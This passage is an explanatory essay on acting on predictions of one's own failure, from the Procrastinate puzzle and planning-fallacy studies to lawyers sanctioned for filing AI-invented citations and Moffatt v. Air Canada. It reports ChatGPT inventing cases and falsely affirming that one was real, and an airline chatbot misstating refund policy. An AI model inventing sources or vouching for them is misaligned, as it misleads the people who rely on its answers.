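| Mild illness, and the first injection alone kills | 10 | 9 | −90 | 99% |
| Fatal illness, and the first injection alone kills | 10 | −89 | −90 | 1% |

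If the illness is mild, almost any doubt about the second injection is a reason for Stella not to start. But if it is fatal, she should start even if she probably won't finish the treatment, because the patient has almost nothing to lose.

A possibilist will object that this treats Procrastinate's choice as if it were outside his control, like a coin toss, when he can decide to write.

### What he can settle now

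Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, takes this objection seriously, because someone who treats his own temper or laziness as a fact about the world, like the weather, seems to disown it. But people who manage themselves well routinely treat their faults this way. Someone who overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if he could in principle save it for visitors. And someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't buy a plane ticket she won't use.

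Securitism, a group of intermediate views, distinguishes failures that a person can prevent now from those he can't. Suppose Procrastinate would fail only because he already intends to accept and do nothing. He could drop that intention today, so his prediction gives him no reason to decline, and he should accept with the intention of writing the review. Now suppose he would put the work off next month whatever he resolved today. He can't secure the review today, so he should treat the failure as given.

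This seems the best answer to whether a person may treat his own unreliability as something to predict. He may, to the extent that no decision he can make now would change it. Critics point out that securitism keeps some of actualism's unwelcome results. For example, if the murderer's resolutions never last until the next day, securitism can still imply that he should kill one person today.

Securitism also gives Procrastinate a reason to look for something stronger than a resolution. Suppose his chance of writing is 30%, so accepting is worth 3 and he should decline. If agreeing to show a colleague a page every Friday would raise the chance to 70%, and the nuisance would subtract 1, accepting would be worth 7 − 1 = 6. He should then accept, provided that he makes the agreement with his colleague first.

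Other philosophers, including Jackson and Pargetter themselves, keep both of the original verdicts, that Procrastinate ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and write. He can't do both, but Jackson and Pargetter argue, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to. If he said yes and wrote, the reason for saying no, that he wouldn't write, would disappear. Their view implies that he ought to accept and write even though it is false that he ought to accept. It also gives him little help in answering the editor's email.

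Michael McKinsey instead argues that the duties are ranked. Procrastinate's first duty is to accept and write, and his second, if he won't do that, is to decline. This fits how an editor might judge Procrastinate. If he declines, she can regret that he isn't the kind of person who would have finished, but if he accepts and writes nothing, he has failed her both by not writing and by not declining.

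### Promising against the evidence

Accepting an invitation to review a book normally means promising to review it. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes a problem for anyone who makes such a promise with a poor record:

1. If the evidence makes it likely that you will fail, you should not believe that you will succeed.
2. A promise is sincere only if you believe that you will keep it.
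3. So if you promise something that you will probably not do, you are either irrational or insincere.

He defends the second step by comparing "I promise to write it" with "I will write it, I promise". Both express the same promise, and the second plainly includes the assertion "I will write it", which nobody can sincerely make without believing it.

The problem goes well beyond book reviews. In *The Promising Puzzle*, Brinkerhoff mentions promises to stay faithful and to quit smoking, which are among the most important promises people make. If the argument is sound, people should never have made many of them.

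Marušić rejects the first step for actions that are up to us. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013) and his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he argues that our practical reasons for doing something can help make it rational to believe we will do it. Two runners might each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. The first is very fit but needs to win a place by lottery, and she should not expect to run. The second has a place but has abandoned most of her past training plans. On Marušić's view, the second runner can rationally believe she will run, because whether she keeps training is for her to decide.

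He accepts that an observer should go by the evidence. When a patient resolves to quit smoking, her doctor should think a relapse likely, but the patient may believe that she will succeed even though she has read the same statistics.

However rational the patient's belief is, it makes a poor forecast. If 100 runners with a 30% chance of success are all certain that they will run, their Brier score is 0.70. If they all say 30%, it is 0.21. Their certainty may help them to keep training, but even if it raised the number who ran to 40, their score would still be 0.60, so the organisers shouldn't rely on the runners' certainty when deciding how many medals to order.

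Ignoring the record can also leave people without a reason to take precautions. A gambler asks a casino to ban him because he expects to give in. Marušić can answer that the ban makes quitting easier, which is a reason to ask for it whatever the odds. But a gambler who enjoys seeing his friends at the casino might reasonably accept some extra difficulty if he thought he would succeed anyway. Staying away is so clearly the better choice because he is likely to fail. Marušić allows that people sometimes need to look at themselves as an observer would, and says it may be improper for Procrastinate to promise the review unless he does something to make the promise credible. This brings Marušić close to his opponents, since the obvious way to make a promise credible is to provide evidence that one will keep it.

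*Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef, 2015) argues that responsible people in this position promise only to try. *What's wrong with promising to try?* (Marušić, 2017) replies that if doing the thing is entirely up to us, such a promise makes a choice look like bad luck. It can also place an unfair burden on the other person. An editor who hears "I'll try" knows that she may need another reviewer, but not how urgently she needs one.

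The editor would learn more from a number. In Marušić's example of a train with a 66% chance of being on time, believing outright that it will be on time goes against the evidence. A reviewer with a 66% chance of finishing also goes against the evidence if he tells the editor "I will write it". Yet with the values used earlier, accepting would be worth 6.6, more than declining. He can offer to write the review, tell her the odds, and let her decide, since she would bear much of the loss if he didn't finish.

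### How badly people predict their own work

The reviewer can state the odds only if he knows them. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published five studies of the planning fallacy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In the first study, 37 psychology students finishing a thesis predicted when they would submit it, and when they would submit it if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

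| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if all went well | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Prediction if all went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had given as their best guess. The average thesis took a week longer than their average worst-case prediction.

In another study by the same researchers, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. They met those dates only 13%, 19% and 45% of the time. If Procrastinate were no better calibrated, and a late review were worth nothing, he should decline even when he felt 99% sure of meeting the deadline, because his actual chance would be 45%, which is below one half.

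People seem to make this mistake even when they remember their past delays. When students in the 1994 studies thought aloud about their predictions, they mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned earlier projects. When asked about past delays, they tended to blame unusual events, such as a computer breaking down, that they didn't expect to happen again. In a 1997 survey, Canadian taxpayers posted their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted, although they remembered fairly accurately how late they had been in earlier years.

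People don't always underestimate how long work will take. Students who predicted when other students would finish made more use of past performance but overestimated how long the work would take. So Procrastinate's colleagues might be too pessimistic about him. A 2012 review by Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen also found that people tend to overestimate the time needed for very small tasks.

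Marušić's view would also gain some practical support if optimistic predictions made people work faster. Buehler, Griffin and Johanna Peetz tested this in 2010 by nudging some people towards earlier predictions. These people finished tasks earlier when the work took a single sitting. They also started projects with several stages earlier, but did not finish them earlier. For most people, including Procrastinate, a book review is a project with several stages.

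The usual remedy is to start from the record of similar cases. In one of the 1994 studies, some students had to work out when they would finish an assignment if they left it as late as they usually did, and then describe how that might happen this time. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average. Thinking about past assignments was not enough by itself, so Procrastinate, who finished three of his last ten reviews, has to start his prediction at 30% and raise it only if he has a good reason.

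Governments use the same method, called reference class forecasting, for large projects. In 2004, planners expected a new tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million, including a reserve for overruns. Consultants compared it with earlier rail projects and concluded that the city should allow £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of more than £750 million, and it was shorter than planned. The forecast based on similar projects was better than the planners' forecast, but still far too low. One project can't show whether the 80% figure was wrong, since one in five should go over budget even if it was right.

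### Relying on people and trusting them

An editor can predict what Procrastinate will do using the same methods a company uses for hard drives. If 60% of her reviewers deliver, she can commission five reviews for every three she needs. But she may feel let down by a reviewer who fails to deliver, in a way that nobody could reasonably feel about a hard drive.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) made this difference central to the philosophy of trust. Politi (2022), in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, sums it up by saying that the people we trust can betray us, while tools can only disappoint us. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours are said to have set their clocks by it. They relied on him much as they relied on the clocks. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust, because he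 was walking for his own reasons and had promised them nothing.

Some philosophers say that trust is reliance plus a belief about motives. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) gives the example of someone who trusts you with a car. That person thinks you will probably look after it, but also presumes that you want to, and not only for your own benefit. This account fits trust between friends better than trust between strangers. A customer can trust a mechanic to fix her brakes without supposing that he cares about anything except being paid and keeping his word.

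In *Trust within Reason* (1998), Martin Hollis distinguishes predictive trust from normative trust. Predictive trust is expecting that someone will do something, as one expects a car to start. Normative trust is expecting it *of* him, because it is the right thing to do. Either can exist without the other. A shopkeeper may be sure that a teenager will steal if she leaves the till open, and still expect of him that he won't. A burglar may be sure that a family will leave for church at ten, though they have no duty to be out of the house.

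Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) explains trust through commitments instead of motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. To distrust him is to believe that he has the commitment but not rely on him to meet it. If he has no commitment, neither word applies. The editor doesn't distrust a novelist who has never agreed to review anything for her, although she is quite sure he won't send her a review.

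This explains why a person who always lets people down is predictable without being trustworthy. Suppose Nina always arrives 40 minutes late. Friends who want to eat at eight can invite her for twenty past seven, and she will walk in at eight. They have corrected for a constant error, as the players in the missile game could. But she told them she would be there at twenty past seven, and she wasn't. If she is always late because she doesn't care about keeping people waiting, being late by the same amount every time doesn't make her more trustworthy.

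The correction is also less secure than one for a machine, because Nina may realise that dinner is really at eight and start arriving at twenty to nine. The friends could avoid this by agreeing with her that she will come "when she comes" and that they will eat without her. She would then have no commitment to break, so they would have no reason to distrust her, even if she arrived at the same time as before.

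In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley argues that trustworthy people avoid commitments they won't fulfil, either by doing what they said they would or by being careful about what they agree to. A Procrastinate who knows he won't finish a review and declines it is therefore being trustworthy, although nobody can rely on him for a review. He resembles an AI agent that refuses tasks it would get wrong. For both, declining isn't enough by itself. Someone who never agreed to anything would never break a promise, but he would be of little use to his colleagues and probably not a very good friend.

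### Does a predicted failure excuse anyone?

Being able to predict that someone will do wrong doesn't show that he couldn't have done otherwise. Baker knows that his wife will say no if he suggests going out to dinner tonight, but he still thinks she is free to say yes. If Procrastinate accepts and writes nothing, his record doesn't excuse him. It makes his position worse, because it shows that he should have declined or taken precautions.

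It is harder to say whether the prediction excuses the lesser wrong that he does to avoid the greater one. Baker discusses a tennis player, Bob, who has just lost a match and will hit his opponent if he goes to the net to shake hands. Walking away seems the right thing to do, but it is rude, and a bad temper is a strange excuse for rudeness. Baker thinks ordinary morality contains three beliefs that cannot all be true:

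1. If your state of mind will lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive reason to avoid that situation, provided that you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. If you have decisive moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it.
3. An act that would otherwise be wrong is not justified by the fact that you would freely do something worse instead.

The first two justify Bob in walking away, which contradicts the third. One might answer that he is to blame for his temper and not for walking away. Baker replies by imagining a second player who has the same temper and is just as angry, but controls himself and shakes hands. The second player has behaved better, so Bob must have done something wrong besides being angry.

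Bob's failure to control himself doesn't show that he should have gone to the net. If he really would have thrown a punch, walking away was the best choice he could rely on himself to carry out. His opponent can still have a complaint, which Bob can acknowledge by apologising later. Similarly, in Baker's version of the story, the book's author is a friend of Procrastinate's whose ideas other reviewers would miss. Procrastinate is right to decline the editor's request, but he may still owe his friend an apology for not being someone who could say yes.

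Another worry is that predicting a person's behaviour may change our attitude to him. *Freedom and Resentment* (P. F. Strawson, 1962) contrasts two attitudes. We can deal with a person as someone who owes us things and can resent it when he doesn't deliver, or we can take an "objective attitude" and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. An editor who thinks of Procrastinate only as a reviewer with a 30% completion rate has moved towards the objective attitude.

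But she can take his record into account without treating him as a piece of equipment. She could give him a false deadline a month before the real one, which manages him without his knowledge and stops working when he finds out. Or she could tell him that his last two reviews never came, ask what would be different this time, and agree with him on a date after which she will give the book to someone else. Both approaches use the same prediction, but in the second he can dispute it, suggest a precaution of his own, or admit that she is right and decline.

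If the editor says nothing, sends Procrastinate the book and makes no other arrangement, she is partly at fault. The law sometimes takes a similar view of people who rely on an agent they know is likely to fail. Her fault doesn't reduce Procrastinate's. The author who waited a year for a review can reasonably complain to the editor that she should have known better and to Procrastinate that he said he would write it.

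## Lawyers who filed invented citations: blame when failure could be foreseen

Language models sometimes invent court cases, so a lawyer who lets one find the cases for a brief (a written argument to a court) is in a similar position to the editor who relies on Professor Procrastinate and makes no other arrangement. In early 2023 few lawyers knew that models did this, but courts have since become much less willing to accept that ignorance as an excuse.

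### Mata and Ayinde

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had little access to federal cases through his usual research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it for cases that would help Mata, and it made some up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to the court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had checked the style but hadn't read any of the cases.

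Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz sent excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, although Schwartz had been unable to find one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, when he looked for it. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a claim about one man's death turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the answer was yes.

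In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz's excuse for relying on invented cases was that he "just never thought it could be made up". Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a second lawyer and their firm, and required them to write to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion.

Castel had raised the matter himself, so under the court's rules he could penalise the lawyers only for bad faith, not for carelessness. Bad faith can include "conscious avoidance", or being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Castel called the situation unprecedented. He blamed Schwartz for ignoring warnings about particular citations, and didn't rely on any general knowledge that chatbots invent cases. Those warnings gave Schwartz good evidence that the chatbot had failed in this case, even if he knew nothing about how often it failed.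 LoDuca's fault was closer to the editor's, because he made no inquiry at all, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

Two years later, the English High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI and said she had copied a citation from her own list of cases. In the second, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor said he had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The judges noted that lawyers already had access to published guidance about this risk, and said guidance alone was not enough.

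According to Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI*, the court said that the barrister could have checked her cases on a public website or in her professional library. It found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but did not pursue it, partly because she was so junior and her regulator was already investigating her.

### The 2026 rulings

In February 2026, a federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the judges asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, which they didn't believe. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for the court that if ignorance of the risks had ever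 been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

In June, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write briefs and prohibited AI, but no licensed lawyer read the cases the graduates cited. When the lawyers discovered that two cases didn't exist, they told the court that the citations were typing errors for two real cases with similar names, but neither real case supported the argument.

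In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit said that the lawyers broke the rules by signing and filing the briefs, not by using AI. They would have broken the same rules if a person had invented the cases. Lawyers must check their citations whether or not AI errors are foreseeable, but foreseeability affects how serious the failure to check is. A lawyer who copies a citation from a respected textbook without looking it up is careless, but one who knows that chatbots invent citations and still copies one unchecked is closer to reckless.

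The penalty also depends on what the lawyer does after filing the false citations. One court said that a prompt admission would probably have brought a lighter penalty, and the other said that it might have. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a lawyer who gave the lawyers who uncovered his false citations what the judge called the "runaround", and had to pay them nearly $39,000.

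Opposing lawyers don't always catch the errors. The government's lawyers didn't flag the invented cases in *LNU*. In a Mississippi case described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides cited invented cases, and the judge removed all four lawyers.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, an increase of about five a day.

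Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the lawyers' cases where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Judges missed some false citations. In May 2026, Georgia's highest court cancelled a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used invented material.

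### Why lawyers have to check every citation

The best-known measured rates come from a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. They found that research tools made for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Courts still cite these figures, although the tests date from 2024 and the tools have changed since. The figures include answers that cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, so the rate of invented cases alone is presumably lower.

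Lawyers also know what form the failure takes. An invented case usually has a plausible name, a court, a date and a page number in the right format. But they can't tell from reading the brief which of the citations is false.

Suppose that each citation has a 2% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

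A lawyer can reasonably trust almost any single citation and still file a false one in one brief out of three. To bring that rate below 1%, the chance that any given citation is false would have to be no more than about one in 2,000.

Real errors probably aren't independent. ChatGPT invented at least six of the cases in *Mata*, and the same non-existent case, with the same page number, appeared in two briefs from the firm in *LNU*. If false citations always came in groups of five, an average of 0.4 per brief would mean that only 8% of briefs contained any.

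Clustering also makes a spot check more useful. A lawyer who checks five of a brief's 20 citations at random has an 81% chance of finding a false one if five of the 20 are false, but only a 25% chance if one is. Even with five false citations, she would miss all of them nearly one time in five.

The check also has to be independent of the tool. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real was useless, because the second answer came from the same source as the first. Looking a case up in a legal database works better, because an invented case won't be there. Charlotin has built a program that does this automatically.

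Looking up a citation can show that a case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. The Ninth Circuit thinks misrepresenting real cases may be more dangerous in the long run than citing invented ones, because finding these errors often requires close reading. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

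### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Suppose a tool saves a lawyer four hours of research on a brief with 20 citations. Looking up each case takes two minutes, or 40 minutes in all, so she still saves more than three hours. If she spends 15 minutes reading each case, checking takes five hours and she loses an hour by using the tool.

This comparison can understate the time the tool saves, because a lawyer who does her own research also has to read the cases. Reading counts as extra time only if the four-hour estimate left it out. If checking takes more time than the tool saves, she should do the research herself, or use the tool for a task where errors matter less, such as suggesting search terms. The time needed for checking isn't by itself a reason to file the brief unchecked.

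To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, American lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, that someone notices every invented case, and that the only loss is a $3,000 fine. The expected loss is 33% of $3,000, or about $1,000, while looking up all the cases costs $200. She should look them up.

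Reading all 20 would cost $1,500, and its main benefit is finding real cases that don't support the argument. If 5% of the citations have this fault, the chance of at least one is 64%, so reading is worth the cost when the resulting loss, L, would be above about $2,300. L includes other people's losses, and Castel lists the opponent's wasted money, the court's time and the client's loss of arguments based on real cases. A lawyer who counted only fines, and expected to escape most of them, would underestimate L and might decide not to read.

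### Lending a car to a bad driver

The law dealt with people who rely on someone unsafe long before chatbots existed. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a car owner can be liable for a crash if he lends the car to someone he knows, or should know, is unfit to drive, such as a drunk friend. The driver's unfitness must also have caused the crash. If another car ran a red light and hit the friend while he was waiting at a junction, the owner wouldn't be liable on this ground.

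For the owner to be liable, it is enough that he knew the friend was much more likely than other drivers to crash, even if he didn't know when or where. His liability doesn't excuse the friend, whom the victim can also sue.

Unlike the friend who borrows the car, a chatbot can't be sued. The car owner also loses control once the friend drives away, so his only real precaution is to keep the keys. A lawyer, however, can inspect each citation before it does any harm, so courts let her use an unreliable tool but require her to check its work.

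The closest equivalent for lawyers is supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations.

### How much must someone foresee?

In negligence law, the question is usually what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Two rulings about one fire show how much the answer depends on who is doing the predicting. In 1951, oil from a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spread across Sydney Harbour and caught fire near a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's owners lost their case in 1961 because, on the evidence presented, nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships won in 1966 because the court, which had different evidence, found that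 a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire.

Courts apply a similar distinction to invented citations. In Charlotin's database entries for late April and early May 2026, most people without a lawyer received only a warning, while about half the lawyers had to pay money. A person arguing her own case may never have heard of *Mata*, but a lawyer has less excuse for not knowing it.

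The defendant generally has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, but not its details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that this was enough for liability. This raises the generality problem again, because whether the harm was foreseeable depends on whether it is described as a burn or as an explosion of paraffin vapour, and courts have no exact rule for choosing the description.

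A lawyer who knows ChatGPT's record can predict that it will sometimes produce a case that doesn't exist, though no lawyer could predict that it would produce one called *Varghese*.

Foreseeing a harm doesn't always create a duty to prevent it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club could ignore such a small risk. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, the judges added that ignoring even a small risk requires a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. A lawyer would find it hard to give such a reason for not looking up a citation, which takes two minutes.

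### The airline and its chatbot

The lawyers had to answer for believing a chatbot, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a company had to pay a customer who believed its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

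The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to think one part was less accurate than another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

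The two outcomes are consistent because a lawyer who files a brief is more like Air Canada than Moffatt. She passes the output on to people who are entitled to rely on it, and she is better placed than they are to check it. Moffatt saw only one of the chatbot's answers, while an airline can test its chatbot on thousands of questions and estimate how many customers will get a wrong answer.

Air Canada might have had a better defence if the chatbot had displayed a clear warning that its answers could be wrong. But the same warning under every answer wouldn't have shown Moffatt which ones to doubt. He would have had to check each against the rest of the website, leaving little point in asking the chatbot. A general warning is more useful to a lawyer, who has to look up her cases anyway.

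### When nobody can explain the failure

In these cases it was fairly easy to show what had gone wrong. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) argues that it will often be much harder, and discusses cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. To win on the basis of fault, a victim usually has to show that someone's carelessness caused the injury. Under product liability, she has to show that a defect did. If nobody could predict what the system would do or explain afterwards why it did it, she may be unable to prove that there was carelessness or a defect, or that it caused the injury. Even an expert with access to the company's data and records could struggle.

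One reply is that the victim can look for an earlier fault. If a company knows its robot sometimes fails to detect people on the floor, it can be careless in sending the robot into a busy station without a second sensor. The victim doesn't have to explain why the software missed her. Similarly, traditional common law holds a dog's owner liable if he knew the dog tended to bite, even if nobody can say why it bit a particular visitor.

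This reply works well for fault but less well for causation. In *Mata*, looking up the cases would certainly have revealed the problem. But suppose robots injure 100 people and a second sensor would have prevented 40 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which 40. Courts usually require a victim to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Each victim can show only a 40% chance, so all 100 lose. If the sensor would have prevented 60 injuries, all 100 could win, including the 40 people it wouldn't have helped.

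Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should lighten the victim's burden of proof. A court could, for example, presume the causal link unless the company disproves it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, allows a similar presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the link is likely.

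The reply also holds only if someone knew, or should have known, about the tendency to fail. The first victims of a new kind of failure may be unable to argue this. And if liability depends on knowledge, a company may prefer not to measure how often its product fails. The rule on conscious avoidance covers a company that strongly suspects a problem and chooses not to look. A company with no such suspicion can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have tested the product.
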